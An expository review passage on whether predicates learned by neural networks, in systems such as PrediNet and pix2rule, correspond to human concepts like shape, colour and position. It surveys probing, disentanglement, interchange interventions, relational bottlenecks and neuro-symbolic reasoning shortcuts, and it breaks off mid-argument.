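# Do predicates learned by neural networks correspond to human concepts such as shape, colour or position?

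## What a learned predicate is, and what it would mean for it to match a concept

A predicate is a function that takes one or more objects and returns true, false or a degree of truth. "X is red" is an object-level predicate because it takes one object, and "X has the same colour as Y" is a relational predicate because it takes two. In traditional logic, a person chooses the predicates and defines what they mean. A neural network can instead learn predicates from examples, and researchers disagree about whether these correspond to the concepts people use to describe the same examples, such as shape, colour or position.

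A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The known answers usually concern only the final output, so the middle of the network comes to compute what it does because doing so lowered the error in that output.

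The designers do fix the form that a predicate can take. Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, a system that learns predicates and logical rules together from images, give relational predicate number j the form

binary(X, Y, j) = tanh(W_j · [X, Y, X − Y] + b_j)

where X and Y are lists of numbers that encode two patches of an image, the square brackets join three such lists end to end, W_j is a list of weights and b_j a constant. The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 (false) to 1 (true). An object-level predicate has the same form with X alone. The designers also choose how many predicates there are, in this case eight object-level and sixteen relational ones. Training supplies the weights, and the weights settle which predicates they are.

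A learned predicate can be very different from anything a person would have chosen. Suppose a network encodes colour as a single number, 1 for red, 2 for green and 3 for blue, and the training label is "true" whenever two objects share a colour. No single predicate of the form above can compute "same colour" from these codes. But training might well produce tanh(10(X − Y) − 5), which is close to 1 if X has the higher code and close to −1 otherwise. A later layer then outputs "true" when this predicate is false for both (X, Y) and (Y, X). The network labels every pair correctly, but the predicate it learned means "X comes after Y in the list red, green, blue", a relation we have no word for.

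Asking whether a learned predicate matches a human concept requires a named concept to compare it with. A named concept is a property, such as shape, colour or position, that the makers of a dataset varied and labelled. The literature also calls it a ground-truth factor.

### The Relations Game

Researchers on opposite sides of the dispute have worked with the same images. Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2020), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, devised a family of tasks called the Relations Game to test PrediNet, a network built to output relations between pairs of objects. Each image shows a few coloured shapes on a 3 × 3 grid, and in most of the tasks the network has to label the image true or false according to whether a given relation holds. There are five tasks of interest:

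- "same": the image contains two objects of the same shape, orientation and colour.
- "between": three objects stand in a line, and the outer two have the same shape, orientation and colour.
- "occurs": the top row holds one object and the bottom row three, and at least one of the three has the same shape, orientation and colour as the object on top.
- "xoccurs": as in "occurs", with the further condition that the other two objects in the bottom row are different.
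- "colour/shape": two objects stand anywhere on the grid, and the network must choose among four labels (same colour and same shape, same colour only, same shape only, neither).

The training images use pentominoes, shapes made of five squares joined edge to edge. Eight of these, with their rotations and reflections, give 37 shapes, each in one of 25 colours. Two other sets of objects appear only at test time: 46 hexomino shapes (six squares), also in 25 colours, and plain squares with a striped pattern. Neither set repeats a shape or colour from training, so a network cannot succeed on them by remembering particular objects. For each true-or-false relation, half of the images are positive examples. Among the negative examples, pairs that match only in colour or only in shape are as common as pairs that differ in both, which stops a network from relying on colour alone.

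The original images measure 36 × 36 pixels, with 250,000 examples for each set of objects. Cingillioglu and Russo shrank them to 12 × 12, which loses no information because each block of a shape had filled nine identical pixels. They trained on only 100, 1,000 or 5,000 of these images.

Even this simple world contains far more relations than anyone could name. With n distinct objects, each of the nine cells is either empty or holds one of the n, so there are (n + 1)^9 possible images. A relation is any division of those images into true and false, so there are 2^((n + 1)^9) relations, and Shanahan and colleagues remark that only a few of them make intuitive sense. Object-level predicates are also numerous. The 37 training shapes in 25 colours make 925 different objects, and even ignoring position, there are 2^925 ways to sort them into true and false, one of which is "X is red".

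### Decodable, disentangled, causally used

People who report that a network "has" a concept may mean several things. The weakest is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the network's internal activity. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used the standard procedure. They froze a network, recorded the activity of one layer for many images, and trained a single linear layer to predict the pictured object's shape, colour or texture from that activity. A probe can test for a property the network wasn't trained to predict, such as colour in a network trained only to classify shapes.

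A representation is disentangled if it encodes each concept in a separate part, so that one can be changed without changing the others. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to networks that judge whether two objects are the same. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. If shape and colour are disentangled, an experimenter can edit the network's representation of the first object's shape without changing how it represents either object's colour.

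The "part" in question need not be a single unit of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two hidden units that computes "p and q" for two inputs p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false. Its first layer rotates the pair (p, q) by 20°:

H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
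H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is true if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Each unit mixes the two inputs, so neither unit represents p or q alone. But rotating the pair (H1, H2) back by 20° gives exactly p as the first coordinate and q as the second. The units together therefore represent p and q separately, along directions that don't line up with individual units.

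The most demanding standard is that a part of a network be causally used, meaning that altering it changes the output as the concept it is said to carry would require. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input (the source), records the value of the part, then runs the network on another input (the base) with that value forced into place. In an example from the same network, p is false and q is true in the base, so the output is false, and both are true in the source. If unit H1 carried p, transplanting its value should make the output true. But H1 rises from −0.34 to 0.60, the sum comes to 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the output stays false. Transplanting the first rotated coordinate instead gives a sum of 0.08, so the output becomes true, as it should.

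The same test applies to relational predicates. Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on sequences of four items, w, x, y and z, where the label is true if "is w the same as x?" and "is y the same as z?" have the same answer. If a part of the network encodes "w = x", copying its activations from a run where w and x are equal into one where they differ should reverse the final answer.

Even in a network with a single hidden unit, a concept can be decodable without being disentangled or used. Suppose the unit takes the value 0 for a red square, 1 for a red L-shape, 2 for a blue square and 3 for a blue L-shape, and the network outputs "L-shape" for 1 and 3. A probe that tests whether the value exceeds 1.5 decodes the colour without error. But colour is not disentangled, because the same number also encodes the shape, and no rotation can separate the two in one dimension. Colour isn't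 used either, since moving the unit from 1 to 3 changes a red L-shape into a blue one without changing the output.

Such cases also occur in real networks. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early design for image classifiers. Guessing would have been right one time in seven. The network's weights were still random, and it had no task yet that could use colour. Colour was decodable because the image contains it and the layer had not destroyed it.

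Huang and Chang (2025) give an example from a trained network in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and maintains a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch, plus one extra token from which it computes its answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with the corresponding one from an image with a different count did not change the answer. Huang and Chang's preliminary interpretation is that the count was already fixed in the extra token by then, and that this token no longer used information from the others. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result in recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract grid puzzles.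 Linear probes recovered many task variables, but erasing the directions the probes had found harmed performance little, or about as much as erasing random ones.

A probe can also mislead about whether a concept is present at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a probe may pick up another feature that correlates with the concept, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

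### Neuro-symbolic systems, and why the match matters

The question matters most in practice for neuro-symbolic systems. In these systems, a neural network called the concept extractor maps an input such as an image to symbols, and an inference layer applies explicit logical rules to those symbols to derive the final label. Such systems come in two forms, depending on where the predicates get their names.

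Some systems, such as pix2rule, learn their predicates together with their rules. A finished rule might read "the label is true if predicate 4 holds of X and predicate 6 does not hold of X and Y". The reader can follow the logic but has to work out what each predicate means.

In the other form, a person names the predicates in advance and writes the rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car with a dashboard camera. It has symbols for a green light, a red light and a pedestrian, and a rule that the car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the concept extractor assigns an image a probability of 0.9 for the red light and 0.2 for the pedestrian. If these are independent, the inference layer computes the probability that the car must stop as 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. Training normally uses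 only the final label, "stop" or "go", because labels for the individual symbols are expensive to collect. Training therefore determines what the symbol named "pedestrian" means, even though the person who wrote the rule chose the name.

The connection between a symbol and what it stands for in the input is called symbol grounding. The term comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which Harnad asked how the interpretation of a formal system's symbols could belong to the system itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad proposed building the names of categories up from sensory representations, so that the handling of a symbol would depend on more than its arbitrary shape. Neuro-symbolic systems broadly follow that plan, since a network ties each symbol to images, but this doesn't guarantee that the network ties the symbol to the right thing.

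In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard such systems as interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. A user can then trace a prediction to the symbols behind it and correct a symbol that is wrong. Now suppose that the car's "red light" symbol responds to both red lights and pedestrians, while its "pedestrian" symbol never responds at all. The car still stops whenever it should. This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that predicts the labels correctly and obeys the rules while its symbols have unintended meanings. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will cite a red light. If a user notices that there is no red light and switches the symbol off, the car will drive on with the pedestrian still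 in the road. An engineer can also prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on, but this doesn't protect pedestrians, because the symbol never turns on. Marra and colleagues conclude more generally that a formal guarantee covers what the user intended only if the specification captures that intention and the model's computations match the specified meanings.

### Four views

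Shanahan and colleagues expect the right architecture to produce meaningful predicates. They believe that a network that keeps information in small chunks and processes them in separate channels is under pressure to give each chunk "independent meaning and utility". Cingillioglu and Russo see no reason to expect learned relations to correlate with a dataset's concepts unless something in training pushes the network towards disentangling them. Lepori and colleagues argue that matching concepts can emerge without any special relational design in large vision networks that have first had general-purpose training on other images. Marconato and colleagues hold that where rules and final labels leave the meaning of the symbols open, someone has to impose the match, most directly by providing training labels for the intermediate concepts, which is called concept supervision.

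## The case that relational architectures learn meaningful predicates

Shanahan and colleagues built PrediNet to give a neural network something like the objects and relations of symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programmers write knowledge as logical statements. Other networks could already solve relational tasks in 2020, but Shanahan and colleagues argued that if those networks represented objects and relations at all, the representations were "smeared across the embedding vector", the list of numbers that the middle of a network passes to its later layers.

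Their remedy was to limit the information that later layers receive. Suppose a later layer receives only a few separate numbers about two objects. A number that measures how far the objects differ in colour is useful for many tasks, whatever the other numbers are, whereas one that mixes colour, shape and background is useful only together with others that cancel out the unwanted parts. Training should therefore favour numbers that mean something individually. For people to recognise those meanings, the tasks must also depend on human concepts, as they do in the Relations Game.

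### How PrediNet computes a relation

PrediNet is the middle part of a larger network. A convolutional layer before it slides 32 small filters over the image and records how strongly each one responds at each place. A 36 × 36 image gives 25 overlapping patches. Each patch becomes a list of 34 numbers: the 32 filter responses and the patch's x and y coordinates. A small ordinary network after PrediNet turns its output into a label.

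PrediNet has 32 parallel units, called heads. Each head works in three steps:

1. Attention. The head computes two "queries" from the whole image and compares each of them with a "key" computed from every patch. The better the match, the more weight the patch gets. Adding up the patches in proportion to these weights gives two lists of 34 numbers, E1 and E2, which stand for the two selected objects.
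2. Projection. A matrix of weights, W_S, turns each object into 16 numbers. Each number is the object's position on a one-dimensional scale.
3. Comparison. The head subtracts one object's positions from the other's.

The formula for the last two steps is

D = E1 W_S − E2 W_S

The 16 differences in D are the relations. Each head appends the coordinates of the two objects, giving 20 numbers per head and 640 across all 32 heads.

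The heads select different pairs of objects but share the same 16 scales. If scale 5 measures brightness in one head, it measures brightness in all of them, much as "brighter than" keeps its meaning whichever objects we compare.

This design lets Shanahan and colleagues read the output as logic. For head h and scale i, they define the proposition

ψ_i(d, e1, e2): d is the distance between objects e1 and e2 on scale i

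The full output corresponds to 32 × 16 = 512 such propositions joined by "and". The network sets the values of d so that every proposition is true, and only these values change from image to image. Each relation is thus a graded predicate of two objects.

Subtraction gives these relations three properties whatever the weights are. Two objects with identical features differ by zero on every scale, swapping any two objects reverses the sign, and the difference between X and Z is the difference between X and Y plus the difference between Y and Z, as with heights or ages. The predicates of pix2rule aren't guaranteed to have these properties, because their formula includes X and Y themselves as well as X − Y. But subtraction guarantees only the form of the relation, so the properties hold equally for a scale of brightness and for a scale that measures nothing we have a word for.

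### Accuracy on unseen objects

To test the design, Shanahan and colleagues kept the convolutional layer and the output network fixed and swapped only the middle part. Two of the alternatives were ordinary networks with one and two layers. Another was a relation network, which passes every pair of patches through a generic two-layer network and averages the results. The last was multi-head attention, the mechanism used in Transformers, which selects patches much as PrediNet does but passes on their features instead of differences between them. All were trained on pentominoes. Their accuracies on the unseen hexominoes, in per cent and averaged over ten runs, were:

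| Task | One layer | Two layers | Relation network | Multi-head attention | PrediNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | 96.1 | 96.4 | 73.2 | 94.7 | 100 |
| between | 98.7 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| occurs | 88.0 | 94.8 | 61.6 | 88.4 | 98.5 |
| xoccurs | 81.5 | 84.4 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 95.4 |
| colour/shape | 66.1 | 66.9 | 43.9 | 96.9 | 97.8 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first four tasks and 25% on the last. On the striped squares, PrediNet stayed above 95% on all four true-or-false tasks, while the best alternative fell to 80.8% on "xoccurs".

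The relation network also processes objects in pairs, yet its results were poor. Altabaa and Lafferty (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, explain that a generic network applied to two joined lists of features can compute a relation in principle, but it doesn't have to compare the lists. It may instead fit details of the training objects. PrediNet has to compare objects, because its later layers receive little except the differences between their features.

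A further experiment tested whether the learned relations were reusable. Shanahan and colleagues trained each network on one set of tasks, then froze everything except the output network, which they retrained on new tasks. With relations learned only from "between", PrediNet recognised three patterns in columns of objects (AAB, ABA and ABB) with 90% accuracy on the striped squares, which no alternative achieved. With relations learned from five column patterns, it reached 85% on the corresponding row patterns, while all the alternatives remained at chance. However, PrediNet beat only two of the four alternatives when the networks trained on three row patterns and then had to judge whether two rows had the same pattern.

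These results are stronger support than any single accuracy figure for the claim that each relation has "independent utility". But PrediNet's advantage depends on the set-up. Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, repeated the Relations Game but presented the grid as a sequence instead of a single image. PrediNet still scored 99.1% on "same" with hexominoes, but only 67.2% on "xoccurs". On "colour/shape" it scored 74.9%, well behind a Transformer's 89.1%.

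### What PrediNet's relations encode

Shanahan and colleagues trained PrediNet on the "colour/shape" task and ran 10,000 pentomino images through it. To look for meaning in the relations it had learned, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, so that long lists of numbers can be shown as points in two dimensions. They plotted each head's output separately and coloured each point by its correct label.

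In several heads the labels formed distinct clusters, and in some of these, differences in colour lay along one axis and differences in shape along the other. The clusters remained when the same heads processed hexominoes. Nearly all the heads with clear clusters attended to both objects rather than to the background. Neither the heads of the multi-head attention network nor the full output of any network, including PrediNet, showed a comparable pattern, so it appears only in certain individual heads.

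Those heads also mattered for performance. Removing heads at random harmed PrediNet much less than it harmed multi-head attention, and a few heads that attended to both objects matched the full network's accuracy. Shanahan and colleagues describe these results as "suggestive of something we might term relational disentangling".

This evidence supports their view, but the choice of task weakens it. The four labels of "colour/shape" specify whether the colours match and whether the shapes match, so a network must separate the two questions somewhere to succeed. The "same" task would be more revealing because a single true-or-false label covers shape, colour and orientation together, but the published plots don't include it. The pruning test removes whole heads, so it shows that the network needs a head, but not that it uses one axis of that head to represent colour. An interchange intervention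 on that axis could show this.

Shanahan and colleagues also translated PrediNet's output into Prolog, a logic programming language. They trained a small version with eight heads and eight relations on the "between" task and gave it an image. They grouped similar attention patterns into six clusters, then assigned a symbol to each cluster, such as "ob_2", and to each relation. This produced 64 propositions, to which they could add hand-written rules. For example, when they asked which relations have a small value between ob_2 and any other object, Prolog returned four answers.

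The deduction is valid, but it is unclear what the conclusion means for the image. Shanahan and colleagues say that without further analysis "we lack any intuitive understanding of the relations the PrediNet has discovered". It is also uncertain what counts as an object. Most attention falls on the centre of a single object, but some heads attend to halves or corners, and a head can treat the background, or two identical objects, as one thing.

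A proposition can be true and well formed without matching a human concept. Suppose we describe each object by two numbers, a colour code and a shape code, and one of PrediNet's scales adds them. Object X has the codes (2, 1) and object Y has (1, 2), so both sit at 3 on the scale. The proposition "the distance between X and Y on this scale is 0" is true, but it does not mean that the objects are the same, since they differ in both colour and shape.

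A second scale could subtract the shape code from the colour code. X sits at 1 on this scale and Y at −1, so they differ by 2. A network with both scales can solve every task about matching colours and shapes, because it can recover the differences in colour and shape. The difference in colour is half the sum of the two differences, (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The difference in shape is half the result of subtracting the second difference from the first, (0 − 2)/2 = −1. The relations would transfer well to new tasks, but neither would mean "colour" or "shape".

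Principal component analysis could still put colour and shape on separate axes in this network. The network's two scales are the colour and shape scales rotated by 45° and stretched, and the analysis rotates them back if colours vary more than shapes, or the reverse. So the plots don't show whether a PrediNet has a colour relation or two mixed relations. They support the view that a head separates colour from shape, but Shanahan and colleagues made the stronger suggestion that a single number in the output has its own meaning.

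### Relational bottlenecks

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) took the idea of restricting information further in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*. They define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations between objects pass from perception to later reasoning. The later layers then cannot distinguish pictures of a dog, a cat and a dog from pictures of a plane, a car and a plane, because both sequences have the pattern ABA. PrediNet comes close to this definition, although it also passes on positions.

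The usual way to build such a bottleneck is an inner product:

r(X, Y) = ⟨φ(X), φ(Y)⟩

Here φ is a learned network that turns an object into a list of numbers, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The total tends to be larger when the lists are more alike. One network of this kind, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, can learn a relational pattern from as few as four examples. In a test that withheld 95 of 100 objects during training, it was the only network that generalised well to the unseen objects. PrediNet and the relation network were among those that failed.

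Supporters often say that this approach "disentangles" relations from the features of objects, which is different from disentangling colour from shape. A bottleneck may keep the objects' colours from reaching later layers and still pass on a single score that mixes similarity in colour with similarity in shape. CoRelNet, which Kerg and colleagues introduced, computes one similarity score for each pair of objects. It did well on most of the Relations Game but scored only 47.2% on "colour/shape", which requires distinguishing the two kinds of similarity.

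Altabaa and Lafferty address this by computing several inner products for each pair, each with its own learned encoders. Their intuition is that each encoder extracts one attribute, so the resulting list might represent "same colour", "larger" and "to the left". The mathematics doesn't require the encoders to do this. They also report that inner products of this form, with a different encoder for each object, can approximate any continuous function of two objects. The format can therefore make some relations easier to learn than others, but it doesn't rule any out, however strange.

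Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, tested whether a bottleneck makes a network separate two concepts. They trained two networks to judge the similarity of pairs of greyscale shapes that varied independently in size and brightness. Both networks encoded each shape as a list of numbers. The relational network output the distance between the two lists, while the standard network fed both lists into further layers. Principal component analysis showed that the relational network represented size and brightness along perpendicular directions, while the standard network represented them along a curved surface that did not separate them. The relational network also learned faster and generalised sooner to sizes and brightnesses outside the training range.

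The architecture clearly made a difference, since both networks had the same task, but the task already contained the concepts. The correct answer for each pair was its distance in a space whose dimensions were size and brightness. Suppose this is straight-line distance, and that shape B is 3 steps larger than shape A while shape C is 4 steps brighter than A. By Pythagoras' theorem, B and C are 5 steps apart. A relational network that gets all three distances right must place the shapes at the corners of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, which has a right angle at A. The training target therefore makes size and brightness perpendicular. If the target had instead been the difference in the sum of size and brightness, the same network could have learned a single scale that mixed the two. Campbell and Cohen describe their method as intermediate between unsupervised learning and full supervision.

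Even complete success of this kind shows only that the concepts correspond to directions in the encoding space. Rotating all the encoded shapes together leaves the distances between them unchanged, so no single unit has to represent size.

In their other experiment, the network had to find the odd one out among six four-sided figures. Like people, it made more errors as the figures became less regular, meaning that they had fewer properties such as symmetry and parallel sides. A standard image-learning method made errors more like those of baboons. Regularity was also easier to decode from the relational network. A linear model explained 89% of its variation, against 68% for the standard method. Training did not label symmetry or parallel sides, so this is closer to a discovered concept, although the result shows only that regularity can be decoded.

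A learned predicate can also match a human concept exactly except that its scale is reversed. *Two pathways to resolve relational inconsistencies* (2024) describes networks trained on pairs of images in which a shape grows from left to right. One representative network learned a scale of "largeness" that rises between the two images. Another learned a scale of "smallness" that falls, and it worked equally well. Size was the property that changed consistently, so a one-dimensional scale could be expected to track it. When several properties bear on the answer, as in the example of added colour and shape codes, the architecture gives no comparable reason to expect the scale to track a particular one.

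Researchers have since applied relational designs to language models. The Dual Attention Transformer, introduced in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2024), combines ordinary attention with heads that pass on lists of comparisons. It needed fewer examples than a standard Transformer to learn the Relations Game. Altabaa and Lafferty also say that its language version encodes "human-interpretable semantic relations", and they illustrate this with two relation dimensions. In one, the word "model" has high values with "state", "machine" and "mathematical"; in the other, "state" has high values with "mathematical", "model" and "computation". The words in each group are clearly related in topic, but it's hard to name the relation more precisely, and two examples are little evidence about the rest of the network.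 Altabaa and Lafferty leave a detailed analysis of how the model works internally to future work.

In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) trained small models of this design on 10 million and 100 million words. In the 10-million-word comparison, the relational models outperformed matched standard Transformers on a test of grammar, with some of the largest gains in areas such as subject-verb agreement. Using a larger share of relational heads brought no further benefit. Agreement is a relation linguists have named, so the gain fits the idea that relational heads help to represent it. But a grammar score can't show that any of the learned comparisons means "X agrees with Y".

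Such parts may also form in models that weren't specially designed for them. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports that visual relational reasoning in large models that handle images and text can be traced to a small set of internal components.

### Predicates without names

Planning offers a different test, because a planner needs predicates that are strictly true or false. Asai (2019), in *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images*, built an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from it. The code consists of the truth values of learned predicates. Attention units select objects, and every unit applies the same predicates to the objects it selects. This sharing is meant to produce general relations, since a predicate that fits only one pair is of little use elsewhere. The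 network learns the predicates without any labels for them.

Asai tried this on the 8-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 grid. Relations did help the network compress the puzzle. Among networks that reached a set level of accuracy, the one with the fewest weights needed 90 truth values if its predicates took one object each, but only 54 if they took two. Asai then inspected examples that made the first five two-place predicates of a larger network true or false, and interpreted them as follows (columns and rows run from 0 to 2):

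- X is in column 0, row 0, and Y is in row 1.
- X is in column 2, row 1, and Y is in column 2.
- X and Y are both in row 2, and X's column number is lower than Y's.
- X is in column 2, and Y is in column 2, row 0.
- X is in column 1, row 0, and Y is in column 2.

People can understand all of these, but would be unlikely to choose them as basic concepts. Only the predicate about row 2 requires a comparison between the objects. The other four combine a condition on X with a separate condition on Y, so a predicate can take two objects without expressing much of a relation between them. The predicates are readable partly because the input was a hand-built list of each tile's number and coordinates, so the network did not have to discover position from pixels.

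Even so, a standard planner used the predicates' truth values to solve all 40 puzzles. It also solved all 30 problems in a separate test with images of stacked blocks, where Asai supplied the objects as pre-cut image patches. Asai concludes that the predicates "do not necessarily correspond to the human symbols", such as "next", and suggests teaching the network those symbols with some labelled examples.

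More recent planning systems face the same difficulty. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) interprets its invented predicates, such as P2_1, by their role in actions. In a task that involves climbing and carrying, the action "Drop" requires P2_1 and P2_2, which become true through gazing and walking. These roles show what the predicates do in a plan, but not whether P2_1 means "near the target", "facing the target" or some mixture, because each could play the same role.

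Language models can now suggest names for such predicates. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this a substantial improvement on older methods, which often invented predicates with no clear interpretation, but warns that the suggestions still need testing. A formal proof can show that a named predicate is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it corresponds to a regularity in the world.

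## The case that no match should be expected

Shanahan and colleagues expected PrediNet's restricted architecture to give each relation a meaning of its own. Cingillioglu and Russo used the same images with a more restricted system, pix2rule, which has to derive its final answer from the predicates' truth values by logical rules. It was generally at least as accurate as PrediNet. But when Cingillioglu and Russo inspected the most important predicate in one of its rules, they could not connect it with shape, colour or position, and they argued that there had been no reason to expect a connection.

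### From pixels to a rule

For the "between" task, pix2rule processes an image in four steps:

1. Encoding. A convolutional layer applies 32 filters to each of the nine grid cells separately. Each cell becomes a list of 36 numbers: the 32 filter responses and four numbers for its position.
2. Selection. A small network scores the cells for relevance and picks one at random, favouring high scores. It then lowers the score of that cell by 100 and picks again, until it has three objects. By the end of training, each pick is a single whole cell, whereas PrediNet can blend several patches into one "object".
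3. Predicates. The network applies its 8 object-level predicates to each object and its 16 relational predicates to each ordered pair. Three objects give 3 × 8 + 6 × 16 = 120 truth values.
4. Rules. The last part assigns the three objects to the variables X, Y and Z in all six possible ways. A rule counts as satisfied if it holds for at least one assignment.

A single true-or-false label per image trains all four steps together, without labels for objects or predicates. With 100 training images of "between", the basic version scored 90% on the unseen hexominoes, compared with 66% for PrediNet. With 1,000 images, both scored 99%.

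### The semi-symbolic layer

The rules take a form that logicians call disjunctive normal form, or DNF: an "or" of several "and"s. The network therefore needs units that behave like "and" and units that behave like "or". Cingillioglu and Russo build both from an ordinary artificial neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias and applies tanh. In their version, which they call a semi-symbolic layer, the weights determine the bias:

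y = tanh(w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n + β)
β = δ (max|w_i| − Σ|w_i|)

The designers set δ to 1 for "and" and to −1 for "or". As in the predicates, 1 stands for true and −1 for false. Suppose that two inputs both have a weight of 6. The largest weight is 6 and the weights add up to 12, so the bias is 6 − 12 = −6 for "and" and +6 for "or". Before tanh, the unit then gives these values:

| First input | Second input | "And" (bias −6) | "Or" (bias +6) |
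|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 6 | 18 |
| true | false | −6 | 6 |
| false | false | −18 | −6 |

Because tanh maps 6 to almost exactly 1 and −6 to almost exactly −1, the signs give the correct truth values. A weight of −6 negates its input, and a weight of 0 removes that input from the rule.

A more familiar way to make "and" trainable is to multiply truth values between 0 and 1. But with ten inputs at 0.5, a small change in one input changes the product by only 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, as much, so the earlier layers receive almost no training signal. The semi-symbolic layer avoids this by starting with δ near zero, when it is an ordinary neuron with almost no bias, and gradually moving δ to 1 or −1. The network therefore starts learning the predicates before the layer behaves like a logical operator.

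To extract a rule after training, Cingillioglu and Russo zero out every weight whose removal barely affects accuracy. They then choose a cut-off, replace the weights above it with 6 or −6 and the rest with 0, and prune again.

### A rule with numbered predicates

For close analysis they chose one successful run on "between", trained on 1,000 images. The final layer had room for eight rules, and one survived extraction. An image is a positive example of "between" if there are objects X, Y and Z such that:

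- unary(X, 4) is true and unary(Y, 6) is false;
- binary(Y, Z, 6) is true and binary(Y, Z, 9) is false;
- binary(Z, Y, 5) and binary(Z, Y, 14) are true;
- binary(Z, Y, 3) and binary(Z, Y, 9) are false.

This rule classified 97% of the hexomino images correctly, compared with 99% for the network before extraction. Cingillioglu and Russo also rounded the network's truth values to true or false and passed them, with the rule, to the logic solver clingo, which solved 91% of a batch of 64 images.

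They removed the conditions one at a time and measured accuracy on the same batch to find out which ones mattered. Removing relational predicate 6 lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, the largest drop. They then plotted pairs of objects that made this predicate true alongside pairs that made it false, and found "no common pattern of the principal concepts of the dataset".

They attribute this to training, which did not reward disentanglement. The network had to get the label right, and a predicate that mixes colour with position can help it do so as well as one that doesn't, provided the rest of the rule compensates. They conclude that one should not "expect or assume any correlation" between learned relations and the dataset's concepts, and that our ability to decode what a network has learned limits how interpretable such a system can be.

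Two details make this more persuasive. First, the network also had to redraw the image from the selected objects. Judging by the results, it painted an area in the right colour and then cut out the shape with a mask. Its object encodings therefore contained both colour and shape, but predicate 6 corresponded to neither. Second, the rule worked on shapes and colours absent from training, so the network could generalise well without a predicate that people could name. Predicate 6 had its own channel and was clearly useful, as Shanahan and colleagues would have expected, but had no evident meaning.

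A second task let Cingillioglu and Russo separate the effect of learned predicates from that of the logic. Each example was a small graph of three or four points, with given true-or-false properties for the graph, its points and the connections between them. The same DNF layer had to learn which patterns made the label true. Even on the hardest version, where the target patterns averaged about 51 conditions, the extracted rules were 99% accurate. In one rule from the easiest version, the label is true if a point X has property 0 and another point Y has a connection to X of type 1 but not of type 0.

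These properties have numbers instead of names, like the predicates in the image rule. But the dataset specifies which points have property 0, so a reader can draw the pattern the rule describes. The image rule is therefore obscure because of its learned predicates, not its logic. Predicates given by the dataset avoid this problem, but that doesn't show that learned ones have to be obscure.

### How far the evidence goes

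The analysis covers one run and examines one of the seven different predicates in its rule. An 18-point drop in a batch of 64 amounts to about a dozen images. Cingillioglu and Russo judged the plots by eye and didn't score how well the predicate matched each concept, so they could have missed a partial match. They could also have missed a predicate that tracks shape only among pairs that already satisfy the rule's other conditions.

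Their appendix includes another predicate, from a network trained on four tasks at once. This network had an extra layer that combined the first predicates into new ones. Removing a condition on one of these, relational predicate 23, caused a 39-point drop, again the largest. Cingillioglu and Russo show examples of pairs that make it true or false but do not say what it means. The extracted program does define it exactly. Predicate 23 is false only when nine conditions hold, one of which is that the current task isn't "same". The other eight concern numbered relations that nobody has interpreted, so the definition does not explain what the predicate means.

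Extraction also failed often, which limits the choice of rules to inspect. For networks with the extra layer, trained on 1,000 images per task, the median accuracies on hexominoes were as follows, in per cent:

| Task | Trained network | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| same | 100 | 100 |
| between | 100 | 97 |
| occurs | 99 | 79 |
| xoccurs | 98 | 51 |
| all four together | 99 | 55 |

On "xoccurs", the extracted rules did little better than guessing. Cingillioglu and Russo found that extracted rules consistently beat chance only when the network had reached at least 99% accuracy. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning predicates and rules together, and to replacing the weights, which can make a small weight count as much as a large one. The rule they analysed comes from a successful run on a relatively simple task, so it is weak evidence about the predicates of networks that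 solved harder tasks.

There is also a reason for a mismatch that has nothing to do with what training rewards. Inside the tanh, the formula for a relational predicate multiplies X, Y and X − Y by fixed weights and adds the results. If we collect the terms, this is a score for X plus a score for Y plus a constant:

binary(X, Y, j) = tanh(s(X) + t(Y) + b)

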